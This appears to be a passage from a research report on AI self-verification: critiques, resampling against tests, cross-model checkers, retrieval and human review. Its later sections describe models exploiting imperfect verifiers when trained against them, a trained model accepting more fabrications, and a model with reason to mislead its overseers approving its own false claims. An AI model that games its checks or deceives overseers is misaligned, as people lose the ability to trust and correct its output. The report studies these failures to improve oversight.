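Summaries chosen by score were better than those chosen by critique, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. Choosing by score also worked better on SAT puzzles, but choosing by critique worked better on addition and on RACE, a reading test. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

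Part of the gap on summaries may come from clues about the writer rather than flaws in the summary. The training data included summaries by many people, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognize a careless writer's style and give the summary a low score without finding any particular error. That score would be of little use to a reviewer.

More recent evidence also suggests that models are bad at locating their own errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% when it tried the problems again, presumably because a new attempt can succeed without finding the old mistake. It corrected only 13% when the prompt included its own judgment of where the error was. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 16% in the same test.

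Imperfect critiques can still help people. In Saunders's experiment, reviewers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. They were also 50% more likely to find flaws that someone had deliberately hidden in a misleading summary. But some of the extra flaws were trivial, and a convincing critique of a good summary could mislead a reviewer.

### Trying again until an answer passes

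A system can respond to a rejected answer by asking the model for another. This is risky when the model has only false answers to offer, for example because it never stored the fact. If each false answer independently has a 13% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one of five will pass is

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%

With 20 tries, it is 94%. The user sees an answer that passed a check, but not how many answers failed before it.

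When the model is sometimes right, resampling helps, but only up to a limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. No number of attempts makes a passing program more likely to be correct than the tests allow. If *p* is the share of the model's answers that are right, the limit is

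highest accuracy = *p*(1 − F) ÷ [*p*(1 − F) + (1 − *p*)(1 − D)]

With the rates from the earlier example, a model that is right 10% of the time can reach at most 43% accuracy, and one that is right half the time can reach 87%. These figures assume every question is equally hard. In practice, questions that need many attempts tend to be harder, so an answer that finally passes is more likely to be false.

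Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from wrong programs that pass. With that harm included, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation cost nothing. When the model was weak and errors did a lot of harm, the best number was sometimes zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

In a larger study, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests. The share that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had found that weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. Both can be true because weak models write many more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and every right program passes. At Iyengar's two rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong,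 compared with 3% of the strong model's. A developer who upgrades the model therefore has to measure again the share of wrong programs that the tests catch, because it may have fallen.

Asking more judges doesn't always help either. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers to mathematics problems. A single verdict accepted 51% of the wrong answers, and a majority of nine verdicts accepted 53%, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of difficult science questions, using nine verdicts instead of one reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by about a quarter and raised the share of questions the system got right by up to 4.8 percentage points.

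Choosing among samples with a trained probe also brought only a small gain in accuracy on factual questions, as described earlier.

### Adding a second model

A different model may not share the first one's errors, and it has no stake in defending them. How much it adds depends on how often both models accept the same false claim. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues show that

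share accepted by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If each model misses 13% of falsehoods and their errors are independent, both miss only 1.7%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the verdicts of the open models they tested, which would raise this to 4.5%. If the system flags every claim that either model rejects, adding a second model in the example with 1,000 claims would then reduce the falsehoods that pass from 13 to about 5. But if the models' false alarms are independent, the system would flag 171 true claims instead of 90, and only 36% of its flags would be right.

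Using a model from another company as the checker helps little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using both probes and the models' own verdicts. With one kind of probe, pairing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each checker mattered more than how different the checkers were. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

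*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another kind of automated judge tend to fail on the same items. Agreement between two good models may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

A second model could also avoid self-preference, the tendency of a model to favor its own answers, though much of what researchers have measured as self-preference may be something else. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model acting as a judge tends to be uncertain about the questions it answered badly, and may pick a bad answer whichever model wrote it. They therefore measured how much more often a judge picked its own inferior answer than another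 model's inferior answer to the same question.

On one set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own inferior answers with an average probability of 38%. Subtracting its preference for other models' inferior answers left only 5 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, the same subtraction left 23 points out of 44. About half of the earlier findings re-examined this way were no longer statistically significant. Similarly, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that models favor their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they are bad at, and do so less when they reason at length before judging. A model that checks single claims in a fresh context isn't comparing its own answer with another model's, so gaps in its knowledge are probably a bigger problem than favoritism.

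### Outside sources and human reviewers

Retrieval, which means checking a claim against documents, can catch errors no matter how many models share them. It supplies information the model may lack, including about events after its training. However, the cardiology audit shows that a checker can have the right documents and still misread them. Of the 606 claims it rejected, 235 were consistent with the guidelines. Another 50 were correct according to other sources, and the guidelines did not directly contradict them. Many of the 606 were repeats, and only 59 of the 160 distinct claims (37%) were false.

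Retrieval works best when the sources are complete and the claim is specific. Searching for an exact title settles whether a paper exists, but checking a claim about its findings requires a person or a model to read the paper.

People can resolve the cases that automated checks leave open, but their time is limited. In the example with 1,000 claims, a person who reviewed only the flagged ones would read 177 claims and could remove 87 of the 100 falsehoods. Someone also has to review a sample of the accepted claims to estimate how many are false. That sample needs to be fairly large, because if 13 of the 823 accepted claims are false, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them nearly one time in five.

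Human judgments aren't certain either. The people who compared summaries in Saunders's experiment agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time. A sensible approach is to use the model's own check to decide which claims to examine first, then use retrieval for claims that can be checked against a document, and have people review the rest, along with a random sample of the claims that passed.

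### Using the check as a reward

Developers can also train a model to produce claims that pass its own check. Chen and colleagues did this with image captions. As the model wrote each sentence, they asked it whether the sentence mentioned anything absent from the image, and used the probability it gave to "No" as part of the reward. They had the model generate several possible continuations, then trained it to prefer the ones that scored best.

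The researchers had a good reason to use the model's own verdicts, which don't push it to describe things beyond its ability. When they instead trained LLaVA on captions from a stronger model, it described more objects that weren't in the images, apparently because it learned to mention details it couldn't detect.

Chen and colleagues report that their training reduced hallucinations, but the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the model's own checks. Part of the reward also depended on lists of the objects actually in each photograph, and a caption lost that part if it included an object not on the list. The lists covered only certain types of object, so the model's own check was the only safeguard against other invented content.

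A check that works well may stop working once a model is trained against it. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims, of which its check always catches 87 and never catches the other 13. Training against the check removes the 87, which is an improvement, but the detection rate falls from 87% to zero because only the 13 remain. If claims that the check misses earn a reward, the model may also learn to make more of them. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses instead of solving the task.

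Training the check doesn't avoid the problem. The prosecutor models in the previous section learned to label fabrications almost perfectly without using fewer misaligned strategies, and consistency fine-tuning raised agreement on trivia much more than it raised accuracy. A developer who uses self-checks as a reward therefore needs another check that is kept out of training, and has to measure the detection rate again on new errors that people have confirmed.

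### Which errors can a self-check catch?

The table sorts errors by how likely the model that made them is to reject them in a fresh context.

| Type of error | Can the model's own check catch it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A false reason for an answer it has already given | Usually, if the claim is easy to test on its own | Reasoning before answering |
| A mistake in arithmetic or a broken rule | Often, if the model can carry out the check | Running a program |
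| An invented reference | Often, because open questions get different replies | Searching for the title |
| A wrong answer when the right one is stored | Sometimes, if the new question brings it back | Thinking longer, rewording, retrieval |
| A falsehood that the model has stored as fact | Rarely, since every question leads to the same answer | A reliable outside source |
| A fact that was true but has changed | Rarely, since the model may accept both versions | A dated source |
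| A claim about events after its training | Unreliably, since it may also reject true claims | Retrieval |
| Something important that the answer leaves out | No, because there is no claim to check | A reviewer who knows the subject |

Whether a model can catch a false claim it made under pressure depends partly on where the pressure came from. If it came only from the prompt, a fresh context removes it, and the model will often give the true answer, as in the MASK benchmark. But if training has made a model persuasive at the expense of truth, the same habit may affect its verdicts. Wei's prosecutor models accepted more fabrications as training went on, even when asked directly. A model that had a reason to mislead its overseers could also approve its own false claims, and repeating the question in new sessions would not reveal this.
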